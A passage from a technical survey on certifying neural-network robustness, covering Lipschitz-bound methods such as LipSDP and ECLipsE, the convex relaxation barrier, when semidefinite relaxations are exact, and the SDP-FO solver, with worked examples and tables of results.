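In return, the global program needs to be solved only once. For a network with one hidden layer of 3,000 neurons, LipSDP-Neuron took about 12 minutes and LipSDP-Layer took about eight. After that, certifying a new input requires computing only its margin, which can be done while the network is in use. The lifted program of 2018 took about 25 minutes per image, on a different machine.

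For deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into blocks, bounded the Lipschitz constant of each block and multiplied the bounds. Using LipSDP-Neuron on blocks of five layers, they bounded a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons each in about 12 minutes. Multiplying the bounds brings back some of the looseness of the product of norms, because the input change that one block amplifies most need not produce the change that the next block amplifies most.

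### Local Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant that holds only within the ball is enough for a certificate at its centre. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, adapted LipSDP to this purpose by giving each neuron its own range of slopes $[\alpha_i,\beta_i]$:

$$(\Delta z_i-\alpha_i\Delta a_i)(\Delta z_i-\beta_i\Delta a_i)\ \le\ 0 .$$

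They first compute an interval for each neuron's input by bound propagation. The slope range of a ReLU then depends on whether it is stable, as in the local version of DeepSDP. For tanh, the range contains the slopes the function takes over the interval. The biases now matter because they help determine the intervals. Each constraint still involves only one neuron, which avoids the error in the coupled version.

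In the two-neuron example, the local constant around $(-1,0)$ is 0, and the certificate becomes exact. Both neurons are unstable in every ball around the origin, so the local program is no tighter there than the global one.

The certified radius now depends on itself, since the constant has to hold over the whole ball that it certifies and a larger ball may need a larger constant. Hashemi and colleagues solve this by bisection. For a ball in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, they look for the radius at which

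$$\sqrt d\;L_{\rm loc}(\epsilon)\,\epsilon=\frac{m}{\sqrt2},$$

where $L_{\rm loc}(\epsilon)$ is the bound for the ball of radius $\epsilon$. They tried this on one MNIST image and a ReLU network with hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 neurons, trained by Wong and Kolter's method for a radius of 0.05. The local bound was 6.75 and certified a radius of 0.0589. The global bound was 14.38 and certified only 0.0277. Locality thus doubled the radius for this image and took it past the value that the network had been trained for, although the factor of 28 from the change of norm remains in both figures. On random tanh networks, the local bound approached the global one as the region grew.

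Even a local Lipschitz constant covers more than the certificate needs, because it bounds the change between any two points in the ball, while robustness depends only on how each point compares with the centre. Suppose a ReLU's input is 1 at the centre and ranges from $-1$ to 3. The slope between two arbitrary points can be anything from 0 to 1. If one of the points is the centre, the slope is at least $\tfrac12$, which it reaches when the input falls by 2 to $-1$ and the output falls by 1. Hashemi and colleagues define their constraints for two separate input sets, so one set could consist of the centre alone, but for simplicity they worked out only the case in which both sets are the same.

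### Faster estimates for deep networks

With a diagonal $T$, the LipSDP matrix has the same sparsity pattern as the layer-by-layer form of DeepSDP. Xue and colleagues used this pattern to split the large semidefinite constraint into several smaller ones without changing the optimum. When $\tau=0$, each smaller constraint covers the neurons of two adjacent layers. On random networks with up to 50 layers, their program was much faster than LipSDP, especially on networks deeper than 20 layers.

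Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, went further and process the layers in order. Rescale the multipliers of layer $i$ into a diagonal matrix $\Lambda_i$, start with $M_0=I$ and compute

$$M_i=\Lambda_i-\tfrac14\,\Lambda_iW^{i-1}M_{i-1}^{-1}W^{(i-1)\top}\Lambda_i .$$

The large matrix inequality holds in its strict form exactly when every $M_i$ is positive definite and the last one is large enough compared with the output weights. With $n$ hidden layers, the resulting bound is

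$$L=\sqrt{\big\|W^nM_n^{-1}W^{n\top}\big\|_2}\,.$$

This splitting loses nothing if the multipliers are the optimal ones. Finding those would again require considering all layers together, so ECLipsE chooses each $\Lambda_i$ by a small semidefinite program that looks only one layer ahead. Its faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, does not look ahead and uses the formula

$$\Lambda_i=\lambda_iI,\qquad \lambda_i=\frac{2}{\big\|W^{i-1}M_{i-1}^{-1}W^{(i-1)\top}\big\|_2}.$$

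With this choice, every eigenvalue of $M_i$ is at least $\lambda_i/2$, so, by induction over the layers, the final bound never exceeds the product of the spectral norms. For the function $h$ above, the product is 2, ECLipsE-Fast gives $\sqrt2$ and ECLipsE gives the exact constant, 1. ECLipsE-Fast does not reach 1 because it chooses its multiplier without using the output weights, which subtract one neuron from the other.

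For $n$ hidden layers of $w$ neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani estimate that the computational complexity of LipSDP is on the order of $n^4w^4$, compared with $nw^4$ for ECLipsE and $nw^3$ for ECLipsE-Fast. On random networks with 80 neurons per layer, LipSDP-Neuron exceeded a 15-minute limit at 30 layers, and LipSDP-Layer exceeded it at 50. The running times of ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast grew only linearly with depth. ECLipsE, the more accurate of the two, scales less well with width. With 50 layers, it did not finish within 30 minutes once the width reached 300, while ECLipsE-Fast took under 16 seconds at a width of 1,000. On MNIST networks with three layers, all the methods gave similar bounds, so ECLipsE-Fast loses little accuracy on shallow networks.

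Their next paper carries the idea over to local bounds. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), Xu and Sivaranjani refine the slope ranges during the pass through the network instead of computing all intervals beforehand. At layer $i$, the square root of the $k$-th diagonal entry of $W^{i-1}M_{i-1}^{-1}W^{(i-1)\top}$ is a Lipschitz bound $L_k$ for the input of neuron $k$ as a function of the network's input. Over an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\epsilon$, that input therefore stays within

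$$a_k(\bar x)-\epsilon L_k\ \le\ a_k\ \le\ a_k(\bar x)+\epsilon L_k .$$

This interval determines the neuron's slope range. The algorithm then chooses the layer's multipliers and moves on to the next layer. Narrower ranges cannot worsen the optimum of the full program.

As the ball shrinks, more ReLUs become stable. Once all of them are stable, the network is linear within the ball, and its local Lipschitz constant is the norm of its Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives. Xu and Sivaranjani report that their estimates approach this value for small regions. They also have a variant with a closed formula, but it first widens a positive slope range such as $[1,1]$ to $[0,1]$, which discards the information that a ReLU is always active. If the whole layer is linear, the algorithm instead merges it with the next layer.

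A local constant must be recomputed for each ball, so it loses the main practical advantage of a global one. The new methods greatly reduce the computation this takes, but *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable in general than the simplest bound, the product of the norms.

### Networks built to have a small constant

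A loose Lipschitz bound matters less if training keeps the bound small. Pauli and colleagues add the LipSDP inequality to training. For a fixed $T$ and a lower slope of 0, they rewrite the inequality to be linear in the weights. Training then alternates between gradient steps on one copy of the weights and a semidefinite program that adjusts a second copy to satisfy the bound, while a penalty pulls the two copies together. The second copy satisfies the chosen bound after each of its updates, even before training converges, but each update requires solving another semidefinite program.

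Another approach builds the bound into every layer and needs no semidefinite program. An orthogonal matrix preserves the Euclidean length of every vector, so a layer with orthogonal weights has an $\ell_2$ constant of 1. If the activation functions have slopes between $-1$ and 1, the constant of the whole network is at most 1, whatever its depth. The product of norms, usually the weakest bound, is then also 1. A margin of 1 certifies an $\ell_2$ radius of $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of such networks, explains that the certificate takes a single forward pass.

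This approach makes training harder, because the network cannot enlarge its margins by scaling up its weights and has to separate the classes with scores that change slowly everywhere. According to *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), Lipschitz-based certification had struggled to scale to bigger models and to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The LipNeXt architecture updates its weights directly within the set of orthogonal matrices. It replaces convolutions with sideways shifts of parts of the image representation, which also preserve length, and uses an activation function based on the absolute value. Hu and colleagues trained models with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and report certified accuracy up to 8% higher than earlier Lipschitz models at $\epsilon=1$. They also claim the best clean and certified accuracy for this kind of certification on three smaller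 image datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

Such models are far larger than any that a pointwise semidefinite program has handled, but the results are not directly comparable. Orthogonal layers control the $\ell_2$ norm. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, which has 150,528 coordinates, the largest box inside an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1 has a half-width of about 0.0026. If colour values run from 0 to 1, that is less than one step on an 8-bit scale. The method also cannot certify a network that has already been trained in another way.

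A Lipschitz bound proved for exact arithmetic can fail when a computer runs the network, because the computer rounds every intermediate result. Rounding can make the output jump between two nearly identical inputs, so the ratio of output change to input change exceeds the bound. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, keeps the exact network's Lipschitz constant, separately bounds how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the ball, and adds conditions that rule out overflow. He checked the theory in Rocq, a program for verifying mathematical proofs, and tested a certifier based on the theory, using dense networks for images, tables and problems with many classes.

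## 2019 to 2022: How loose the relaxation is, and why

Pointwise semidefinite programs use the position of the ball, which a global Lipschitz constant ignores, but their bounds can still fall well short of the true worst-case margin. Part of the gap comes from dropping the rank-one condition, because the lifted matrix $P$ then no longer has to describe a single input. In deep networks, the limits on the hidden activations come from interval arithmetic or bound propagation and may be much too wide. For smooth activation functions such as tanh, the quadratic constraints are themselves inexact. These errors also build up over the layers, since an overestimated activation in one layer feeds into the next. This is probably one reason DeepSDP's average bounds on random networks more than quadrupled with each extra layer.

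### A single ReLU

The effect of the missing rank condition can be seen in a single ReLU, $z=\max(a,0)$, with an input between $-1$ and 3. If the relaxation sets the input to 0, the true output is 0, but the triangle allows outputs up to $\tfrac34(0+1)=0.75$, and the semidefinite program of Raghunathan and colleagues allows outputs up to $\tfrac12\sqrt3\approx0.87$.

Both numbers are average outputs over two inputs. With equal weights, the inputs $\sqrt3$ and $-\sqrt3$ have average 0, average square 3 and average output $\tfrac12\sqrt3\approx0.87$. The lifted matrix that attains 0.87 is the average of the matrices for these two inputs. But $-\sqrt3\approx-1.73$ lies outside the interval and violates the box constraint $a^2\le2a+3$. The relaxation allows it because the constraint only has to hold on average. If both inputs must lie in the interval and still average 0, the best choice is 3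 with weight $\tfrac14$ and $-1$ with weight $\tfrac34$, which gives an average output of 0.75, the triangle's value.

The excess doesn't affect the maximum of $z$, which both relaxations correctly give as 3. It matters when the score also subtracts a multiple of $z$'s input. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)-\tfrac34\mathrm{ReLU}(a+1)$ is never positive on this interval. The triangle relaxation proves this, but the semidefinite program only gives an upper bound of 0.125.

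The same curve shows the effect of loose intermediate bounds. If the input lies in $[-1,1]$ but interval arithmetic only proves $[-1,3]$, the largest output the semidefinite program allows at input 0 rises from 0.5 to 0.87. Better intervals can remove this part of the looseness, as they did for the adversarially trained MNIST network of 2018, but not the part that comes from the missing rank condition.

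### The convex relaxation barrier

Linear programs are also limited, as Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They considered all methods that replace each activation function with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound over an interval. The tightest such pair encloses the convex hull of the function's graph, which for a ReLU is a triangle. CROWN and the dual bound of Wong and Kolter belong to this class because they approximately solve the same kind of linear program. So none of these methods can do better than the triangle relaxation with the tightest intervals that the relaxation itself can prove.

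Taking the dual of the original, nonconvex problem instead of the relaxed one does not get past this limit, because Salman and colleagues proved that it gives the same bound. This dual attaches a multiplier to each equation $z=\sigma(a)$, and the minimisation then splits into one problem per neuron, which is to minimise a linear function over the graph of $\sigma$. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, and for ReLU that hull is the triangle. The result also covers sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling over disjoint windows.

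The semidefinite program is outside the result because its multipliers act on quadratic expressions such as $z(z-a)$. These contain products of a neuron's output with the activations of the previous layer, so the minimisation no longer splits by neuron. The program is still not always tighter than the relaxations the result covers, as the single ReLU shows.

The theorem does not give the gap between the best linear program's answer and the exact one, so Salman and colleagues measured it. They solved two linear programs for every hidden neuron to find its interval, and one more for every rival class. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 nodes and took more than 22 CPU-years. The table shows some of the results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The exact solver was limited to an hour per image, and its result is a range where it ran out of time.

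| Training and radius | Error under PGD | True worst-case error (exact solver) | Not certified by the best LP | Not certified by Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, $\epsilon=0.03$ | 4.2% | 4.2–5.8% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| Adversarial, $\epsilon=0.1$ | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Ordinary, $\epsilon=0.03$ | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Against the LP bound, $\epsilon=0.1$ | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

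For the adversarially trained network at $\epsilon=0.1$, the exact solver proved robustness for 65.6% of the test images and the best linear program for only 38.4%. At least 27% of the images are therefore robust, but no method in the class can certify them. For the network trained against the linear-programming bound, the gap is under three percentage points. Salman and colleagues also compared radii on ten images per network. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the radius that the linear programs certified was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distance at which PGD found an adversarial example. Some of this difference may arise because PGD does not always find the closest adversarial example.

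Coupling neurons is not the only way past the barrier. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a tighter relaxation that still handles one neuron at a time. The idea is to relax the ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, as a function of all its inputs, whereas the triangle uses only the value of the sum. In the running example, $z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ with both inputs between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, two inequalities of this kind are

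$$z_1\le x_2+\epsilon,\qquad z_2\le\epsilon-x_2 .$$

Each of them involves a single neuron, and their sum is $z_1+z_2\le2\epsilon$, the exact maximum. The semidefinite program only proves $2.41\epsilon$.

Bound propagation has a further weakness for $\ell_2$ balls because it builds its linear bounds for a box around the ball, as Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *SDP-CROWN*. With $n$ inputs, the box's corners are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the center as the ball's surface, and the bounds can be looser by the same factor.

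### Zhang's hyperbola

When is the semidefinite relaxation exact? Zhang studied this for the problem of finding the nearest adversarial example,

$$\min_x\ \|x-\bar x\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_y(x)-f_j(x)\le0 .$$

A lower bound on this distance is a certified $\ell_2$ radius. The constraint puts the last hidden layer's activations in a half-space. Zhang replaced it with a ball of radius $\rho$ around a target $\hat z$, which gives the least-squares form of the problem. The half-space is the limit of such balls as the radius grows and the centre moves away.

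With one neuron the problem is to minimise $|x-\bar x|$ subject to $|\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\hat z|\le\rho$. In the vector picture of the relaxation, where the unit vector $\vec e$ stands for the number 1, the ReLU constraints keep $\vec z$ inside a ball that has $\vec x$ as its diameter. If the target $\hat z\vec e$ lies outside that ball, its distance from the ball is $\|\hat z\vec e-\tfrac12\vec x\|-\tfrac12\|\vec x\|$. This distance must be at most $\rho$, which after doubling reads

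$$\|\vec x-2\hat z\vec e\|-\|\vec x\|\ \le\ 2\rho .$$

A hyperbola consists of the points whose distances from two fixed points differ by a constant. The boundary of the allowed region is therefore one branch of a hyperbola with foci at the origin and $2\hat z\vec e$, provided that $\hat z>\rho$. The relaxation finds the allowed point closest to $\bar x\vec e$, so it projects the clean input onto this branch.

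The tip of the branch is at $(\hat z-\rho)\vec e$, which is the true solution if the clean input lies below $\hat z-\rho$. From the tip, the branch bends back around the origin and the clean input. If the clean input is close to the tip, the tip is the nearest point and the relaxation is exact. If it is further away, the sides of the branch are closer, and the relaxation returns a vector with a component perpendicular to $\vec e$, which no real input has. The switch happens when the distance to the tip equals the radius of curvature there, so the relaxation is exact if and only if

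$$\hat z-\bar x<\frac{\hat z^2}{\rho}.$$

For $\hat z=1$ and $\bar x=-1$, the relaxation is loose only when $\rho$ is between 0.5 and 1. At $\rho=0.4$, the nearest solution is $x=0.6$, at a distance of 1.6, and the relaxation gives this distance exactly. At $\rho=0.8$, the nearest solution is $x=0.2$, at a distance of 1.2, but the relaxation gives only 1.04. From $\rho=1$ on, the clean input meets the constraint, so the distance is 0 and the relaxation is exact.

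For a whole hidden layer $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, the relaxation projects the input vectors onto the intersection of several such regions, one for each neuron. Zhang proved that it is exact if the clean input already meets the constraint, or if

$$\rho<\frac{\hat z_{\min}}{2(1+\kappa)}\quad\text{and}\quad\|W\bar x-\hat z\|_\infty<\frac{\hat z_{\min}^2}{2\rho\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\|W\|_2^2\,\big\|(WW^\top)^{-1}\big\|_\infty,$$

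where $\hat z_{\min}$ is the smallest entry of the target. Zhang calls the assumptions mild, but they are fairly specific. Every neuron must be active at the target. The rows of $W$ must be linearly independent, so the layer can't have more neurons than inputs. And since $\kappa$ is at least 1, $\rho$ must be less than a quarter of the smallest target activation. The half-space of the original problem corresponds to the opposite extreme, a very large $\rho$, and Zhang found the relaxation of that problem to be loose in general.

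### Why a second layer breaks exactness

Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x)) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, applying ReLU a second time doesn't change the true answer. Zhang used this example to show that the second layer still makes the relaxation looser. With one layer, the target condition keeps $\vec z$ inside a ball of radius $\rho$. Adding a second layer makes $\vec z$ the input to another ReLU, and the condition then only keeps it on one side of a hyperbola.

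For a given $\vec z$ at an angle $\theta$ to $\vec e$, the closest $\vec x$ is at a distance of

$$\|\vec z\|-\bar x\cos\theta$$

from the clean input. If $\bar x$ is negative, tilting $\vec z$ away from $\vec e$ reduces the second term. Inside the ball, a tilted $\vec z$ has to be so much longer that the total rises. The hyperbola allows shorter tilted vectors, and the total can fall. With $\hat z=1$, $\bar x=-1$ and $\rho=0.4$, the one-layer relaxation gives the exact distance, 1.6, and the two-layer relaxation gives 1.43. For this clean input, the two-layer version is loose at every $\rho$ between 0 and 1. (Zhang's program places no upper limits on the middle activation, which could tighten it.)

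Experiments on MNIST are consistent with this. Zhang used the activations of one image as the target for another and solved 1,000 problems in each setting. For a convolutional network, the solution had rank one in 100% of cases with only the first layer, and in 0% with two or more layers. The one-layer theorem does not allow zeros in the target, but these targets were ReLU outputs and so probably contained some. The theorem's conditions are therefore likely to be much stricter than necessary. The 0% result is less conclusive, because for this network Zhang used a local search that can miss a rank-one solution.

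### Exactness when the worst input is far from any kink

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification with Exactness Characterization*, found conditions for the margin problem itself, with a fixed $\ell_\infty$ ball. They start from an input $x^\star$ that is at least a local worst case, such as one that PGD has found. For one hidden layer and the objective $v^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)$, let $g$ be the gradient of the objective at $x^\star$, and let $s=|Wx^\star+b|$ be the distance of each ReLU's input from its kink at zero. If no entry of $s$ is zero and

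$$\mathrm{diag}\Big(\frac{|g|}{\epsilon}\Big)-W^\top\mathrm{diag}\Big(\frac{\max(v,0)}{2s}\Big)W\ \succeq\ 0,$$

then $x^\star$ is the worst input in the whole ball and the relaxation is exact. The condition favours steep gradients, small balls and neurons far from their kinks. Only neurons with a positive output weight count against it, because the others contribute concave terms, which do not create false maxima.

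The proof gives explicit multipliers for an S-procedure certificate, including $\max(v,0)/s$ on the ReLU equations and $|g|/(2\epsilon)$ on the box constraints. The displayed condition makes the certificate's matrix semidefinite, and the resulting bound equals the objective's value at $x^\star$.

For a single ReLU with input in $[l,u]$ and $l<0<u$, the condition reduces to $u\ge\epsilon/2$, where $\epsilon$ is half the length of the interval. The one-layer program of 2018 finds the true maximum for this ReLU exactly when the condition holds. It holds for $[-1,3]$, where $\epsilon=2$ and $u=3$, but not for $[-5,1]$, where $\epsilon=3$ and $u=1$. For $[-5,1]$ the program bounds the output by 1.125, although interval arithmetic gives the exact maximum, 1. In the two-neuron example at the origin, the objective is constant along the edge of the box where it reaches its maximum, so its gradient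 with respect to $x_2$ is zero there. The condition therefore fails, which agrees with the loose bound.

A deeper network needs one such matrix inequality per layer, and all of them must hold at once. The multipliers of each intermediate layer appear in two neighbouring inequalities and have to be divided between them. Dvijotham and colleagues argue that the conditions are plausible for adversarially trained networks, because such training makes a network more nearly linear around its inputs. But a single neuron close to its kink can violate an inequality, because its distance $s$ from the kink is in the denominator, and a network with hundreds of unstable neurons will usually have some close to their kinks. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so they are consistent with Zhang's finding that exactness over several layers is rare but do not fully explain it.

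### An exact convex program

Brown and colleagues turned the verification problem into a convex program with exactly the same optimum, so convexity itself does not force a gap. They describe each neuron by two non-negative numbers, its output $z$ and the difference $r=z-a$ between its output and its input $a$, with $zr=0$. The lifted matrix contains all products of these variables and must be completely positive, meaning it is a sum of matrices $pp^\top$ with every entry of $p$ non-negative. After rescaling, each $p$ describes one run of the network, and the lifted matrix is a weighted average of the matrices for these runs.

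The constraints then force every run to be a correct computation. The average of $zr$ must be zero, and $zr$ is never negative, so it is zero in every run. For a linear equation such as $z-r=Wx+b$, Brown and colleagues impose both the equation and its square. A quantity with average $b$ and average square $b^2$ has zero variance, so every run satisfies the equation. Inequalities become equations with an additional non-negative variable, called a slack variable, equal to the difference between the two sides. Each feasible matrix is therefore an average of correct runs, so its score cannot exceed that of the best run.

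The program remains intractable because requiring complete positivity preserves all the difficulty of the original problem. Brown and colleagues relax this requirement, asking only that the matrix be positive semidefinite and have no negative entries, two conditions that a solver can handle. The individual runs may then contain negative numbers, and errors can cancel in the average.

This is what happens in the two-neuron example. For $\epsilon=1$, the optimal matrix of the 2018 program is the average of two runs, at the corners $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ of the box:

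| Input | True activations | Activations in the relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | $(2,\ 0)$ | $(1.71,\ 0.71)$ |
| $(1,-1)$ | $(0,\ 2)$ | $(0.71,\ 1.71)$ |

In the first run, $z(z-a)$ is $-0.5$ for the first neuron and $+0.5$ for the second. In the second run, the signs reverse. For both neurons $z(z-a)$ averages zero, so the matrix satisfies the relaxation. But $r_1r_2$ averages $-0.21$, so the relaxation of Brown and colleagues excludes the matrix. DeepSDP's pair constraint does not exclude it, because it only covers products of one neuron's $z$ with another's $r$. The matrix for the single ReLU on $[-1,3]$ fails a similar test, since $(a+1)r$ averages $-0.63$.

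Brown and colleagues tested how much each group of constraints mattered by removing one group at a time, on the same 100 small random networks they used to compare DeepSDP with the 2018 program. The relative error ranged from 243 to 51,000 without the non-negativity of the matrix entries, and from 63 to 40,000 without the squared versions of the network's equations. The complete relaxation was often exact, and its median gap was orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier programs.

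None of the earlier programs contains all of these constraints, yet their errors were far smaller than those of the stripped-down versions. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the limits that the earlier programs derive from known bounds on the neurons. The quality of a semidefinite certificate therefore depends heavily on these bounds, even for networks with only one hidden layer.

These networks are far smaller than an image classifier, so the experiment does not show how often the complete relaxation would be exact for one. The complete relaxation also needs a larger matrix, because every variable splits into two parts and every input bound needs a slack variable. For the adversarially trained MNIST network of 2018, the matrix would have about 3,800 rows instead of 1,135. A sequence of tighter semidefinite relaxations approaches complete positivity, but these scale even worse.

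### How to recognise a tight bound

For a ReLU network, a solution of rank one proves that the bound is exact. The first column of the matrix then contains an actual input and its activations, and running the network on that input gives the margin the program computed. Numerical solutions never have a rank of exactly one, so Zhang counted a matrix as rank one if its largest eigenvalue was more than 1,000 times the second largest.

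The bound can be exact even when the solution matrix has a higher rank. If two different inputs attain the worst margin, the average of their matrices is also optimal and has a higher rank, and common interior-point solvers return a solution with the highest rank among the optimal ones. Running an attack is a more general test. If it finds an input in the ball whose margin equals the bound, the bound is exact, whatever the rank of the matrix.

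For smooth activation functions, even a rank-one solution needs this check. Their sector constraints allow wrong outputs as well as correct ones, so a rank-one matrix may describe a computation that the network never performs, and restoring the rank condition would not remove this error.

When the bound is negative and no attack succeeds, the true worst-case margin lies between the bound and the lowest margin the attack found. Suppose that the rival class scores $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for $x$ in $[-5,1]$ and the correct class scores 1.05. The true worst-case margin is 0.05, so the input is robust. The one-layer semidefinite program returns a bound of $-0.075$, and its solution has $x=0.25$, where the actual margin is 0.8.

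## 2020 to 2025: Solving the programs for larger networks

The lifted program of 2018 took 25 minutes per image on a small network and was too large to solve for convolutional networks. But a certificate requires only a feasible set of multipliers, so a solver built for certification can skip most of the computation a general-purpose solver does.

### The cost of an interior-point step

Raghunathan and colleagues used an interior-point method, the standard choice for solving semidefinite programs accurately. At every step, the method solves a system of linear equations to move the lifted matrix $P$ towards the optimum while keeping it positive definite.

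With $n$ inputs and neurons, $P$ has on the order of $n^2$ entries. Treating each entry as an unknown gives a system with about $n^4$ coefficients, which takes about $n^6$ operations to solve. Dathathri and colleagues give these rates and estimate that a network with 10,000 activations would need about 10 petabytes of memory.

These are worst-case rates. A solver can first eliminate the entries of $P$, which leaves one equation per constraint. With $m$ constraints, it stores about $m^2+n^2$ numbers, and a step takes at most on the order of $mn^3+m^2n^2+m^3$ operations. If $m$ grows like $n^2$, the number of operations again grows like $n^6$. But the 2018 program has only one constraint per input and four per hidden neuron, about 2,200 for the adversarially trained MNIST network, so $m$ grows like $n$ and a step takes on the order of $n^4$ operations. At that rate, a program that takes 25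 minutes with a 1,135-row matrix would take more than three months with a 10,000-row one. At the roughly cubic growth that Chiu and colleagues assume, it would take about 12 days.

### SDP-FO: the dual as an eigenvalue problem

Dathathri and colleagues called their solver SDP-FO, for "first-order", because it uses only first derivatives of its objective. It searches over the multipliers and never forms $P$.

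Let $x$ contain all $n$ inputs and activations of the network. SDP-FO starts from known bounds on each of them, and uses these bounds to shift and rescale every entry of $x$ to lie between $-1$ and $1$. Adding the constraints to the negated margin with non-negative multipliers $\lambda$ gives a quadratic function, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal L(x,\lambda)=c_0(\lambda)+q(\lambda)^\top x+\tfrac12x^\top H(\lambda)x .$$

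For every input in the ball, $\mathcal L$ is at least as large as the negated margin, so an upper limit on $\mathcal L$ over the box $-1\le x\le1$ is a valid bound. Finding the exact maximum of a quadratic function over a box is hard in general. Dathathri and colleagues instead collect the coefficients in a matrix and introduce further non-negative numbers $\kappa_0,\dots,\kappa_n$:

$$M(\lambda)=\begin{pmatrix}0&q(\lambda)^\top\\ q(\lambda)&H(\lambda)\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathrm{diag}(\kappa)-M(\lambda)\succeq0 .$$

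If the matrix inequality holds, then for $w=(1,x)$

$$q^\top x+\tfrac12x^\top Hx=\tfrac12w^\top Mw\ \le\ \tfrac12\sum_i\kappa_iw_i^2\ \le\ \tfrac12\sum_i\kappa_i ,$$

because no $w_i^2$ exceeds 1. If it fails and the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathrm{diag}(\kappa)-M(\lambda)$ is $-\delta$, adding $\delta$ to every $\kappa_i$ repairs it. The bound becomes

$$f(\lambda,\kappa)=c_0(\lambda)+\tfrac12\sum_{i=0}^n\kappa_i+\tfrac{n+1}2\,\max\big\{0,\,-\lambda_{\min}\big(\mathrm{diag}(\kappa)-M(\lambda)\big)\big\}.$$

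Every choice of non-negative $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ now gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time. The lowest value of $f$ equals the optimum of the 2018 program with the same activation bounds, so the new form is just as tight.

The two-neuron example shows why the eigenvalue correction is necessary. For $\epsilon=1$, the best multipliers are about 0.707, 0.854 and 0.354, which give the bound $z_1+z_2\le2.414$. Suppose the search stops early, at 0.70, 0.85 and 0.34. The certificate's matrix splits into two blocks. One is positive semidefinite once the claimed bound $d$ reaches 2.404, but the other has an eigenvalue of $-0.0067$ whatever $d$ is. So these multipliers do not prove the bound 2.404, which is below the relaxation's optimum of 2.414. The quadratic function that should be non-negative can fall below zero by at most 0.0067 times the sum of the squares of its variables.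 That sum is at most 11: 1 for the constant, 1 for each input and 4 for each activation. Adding $11\times0.0067\approx0.074$ to 2.404 gives 2.478, a valid bound still well below the linear program's 3.

### Steps made of forward and backward passes

SDP-FO lowers $f$ using its derivatives, and the term that is difficult to differentiate is the smallest eigenvalue. If a matrix $A$ depends on a multiplier, the derivative of its smallest eigenvalue is $v^\top A'v$, where $v$ is the matching unit eigenvector and $A'$ is the derivative of $A$. If several eigenvectors share the smallest eigenvalue, each gives a subgradient that can be used in place of the derivative, so a step requires only one eigenvector in either case.

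The Lanczos algorithm approximates this eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by vectors, so it does not need the individual entries. The entries of $M(\lambda)$ are first and second derivatives of the Lagrangian, which consists of the network's layers and some entry-by-entry products. Standard software for training neural networks can therefore multiply $M(\lambda)$ by a vector in roughly twice the time of a forward and backward pass. Convolutions do not have to be written out as matrices, and memory grows only linearly with the number of activations. After each step, SDP-FO sets any negative multipliers to zero.

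The search starts with $\lambda=0$ and the best $\kappa$ for that $\lambda$. This makes $f$ the bound that follows from the output weights and the known intervals of the last hidden layer alone, and later steps improve on it. Dathathri and colleagues used 15,000 steps for fully connected networks, 60,000 for convolutional networks on MNIST and 150,000 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes.

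Lanczos can overestimate the smallest eigenvalue, which would make the correction too small and the certificate invalid. Dathathri and colleagues therefore computed the reported bounds with a full eigendecomposition, which took about five minutes for a convolutional network, compared with 0.1 seconds for 200 Lanczos iterations. On one CIFAR-10 network, the exact bounds differed from the Lanczos bounds by 0.14 on average, while the gap between certificate and attack averaged 0.60. A full decomposition may be infeasible for still larger networks. For these, Dathathri and colleagues suggest using known error bounds for Lanczos, which hold only with high probability.

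### Certified accuracy with SDP-FO

The main experiments used 500 test images per network and considered perturbations within $\ell_\infty$ balls. The smaller convolutional network has about 10,000 activations and 200,000 parameters, and the larger one has about 20,000 activations and two million parameters. None of the networks was trained using a certificate. "Mixed" training averages the ordinary loss and the loss under attack.

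| Network | Radius | Correct on clean images | Correct under PGD | Certified by SDP-FO | Certified by LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 100 neurons, adversarial | 0.1 | 96.8% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 33.2% |
| MNIST, 2 × 100 neurons, ordinary | 0.05 | 98.0% | 46.6% | 28.0% | 1.8% |
| MNIST, smaller convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 99.1% | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller convolutional, mixed | 2/255 | 74.2% | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
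| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional, adversarial | 2/255 | 80.3% | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |
| The same, trained for a radius of 4.4/255 | 2/255 | 72.0% | 62.0% | 46.0% | 20.4% |

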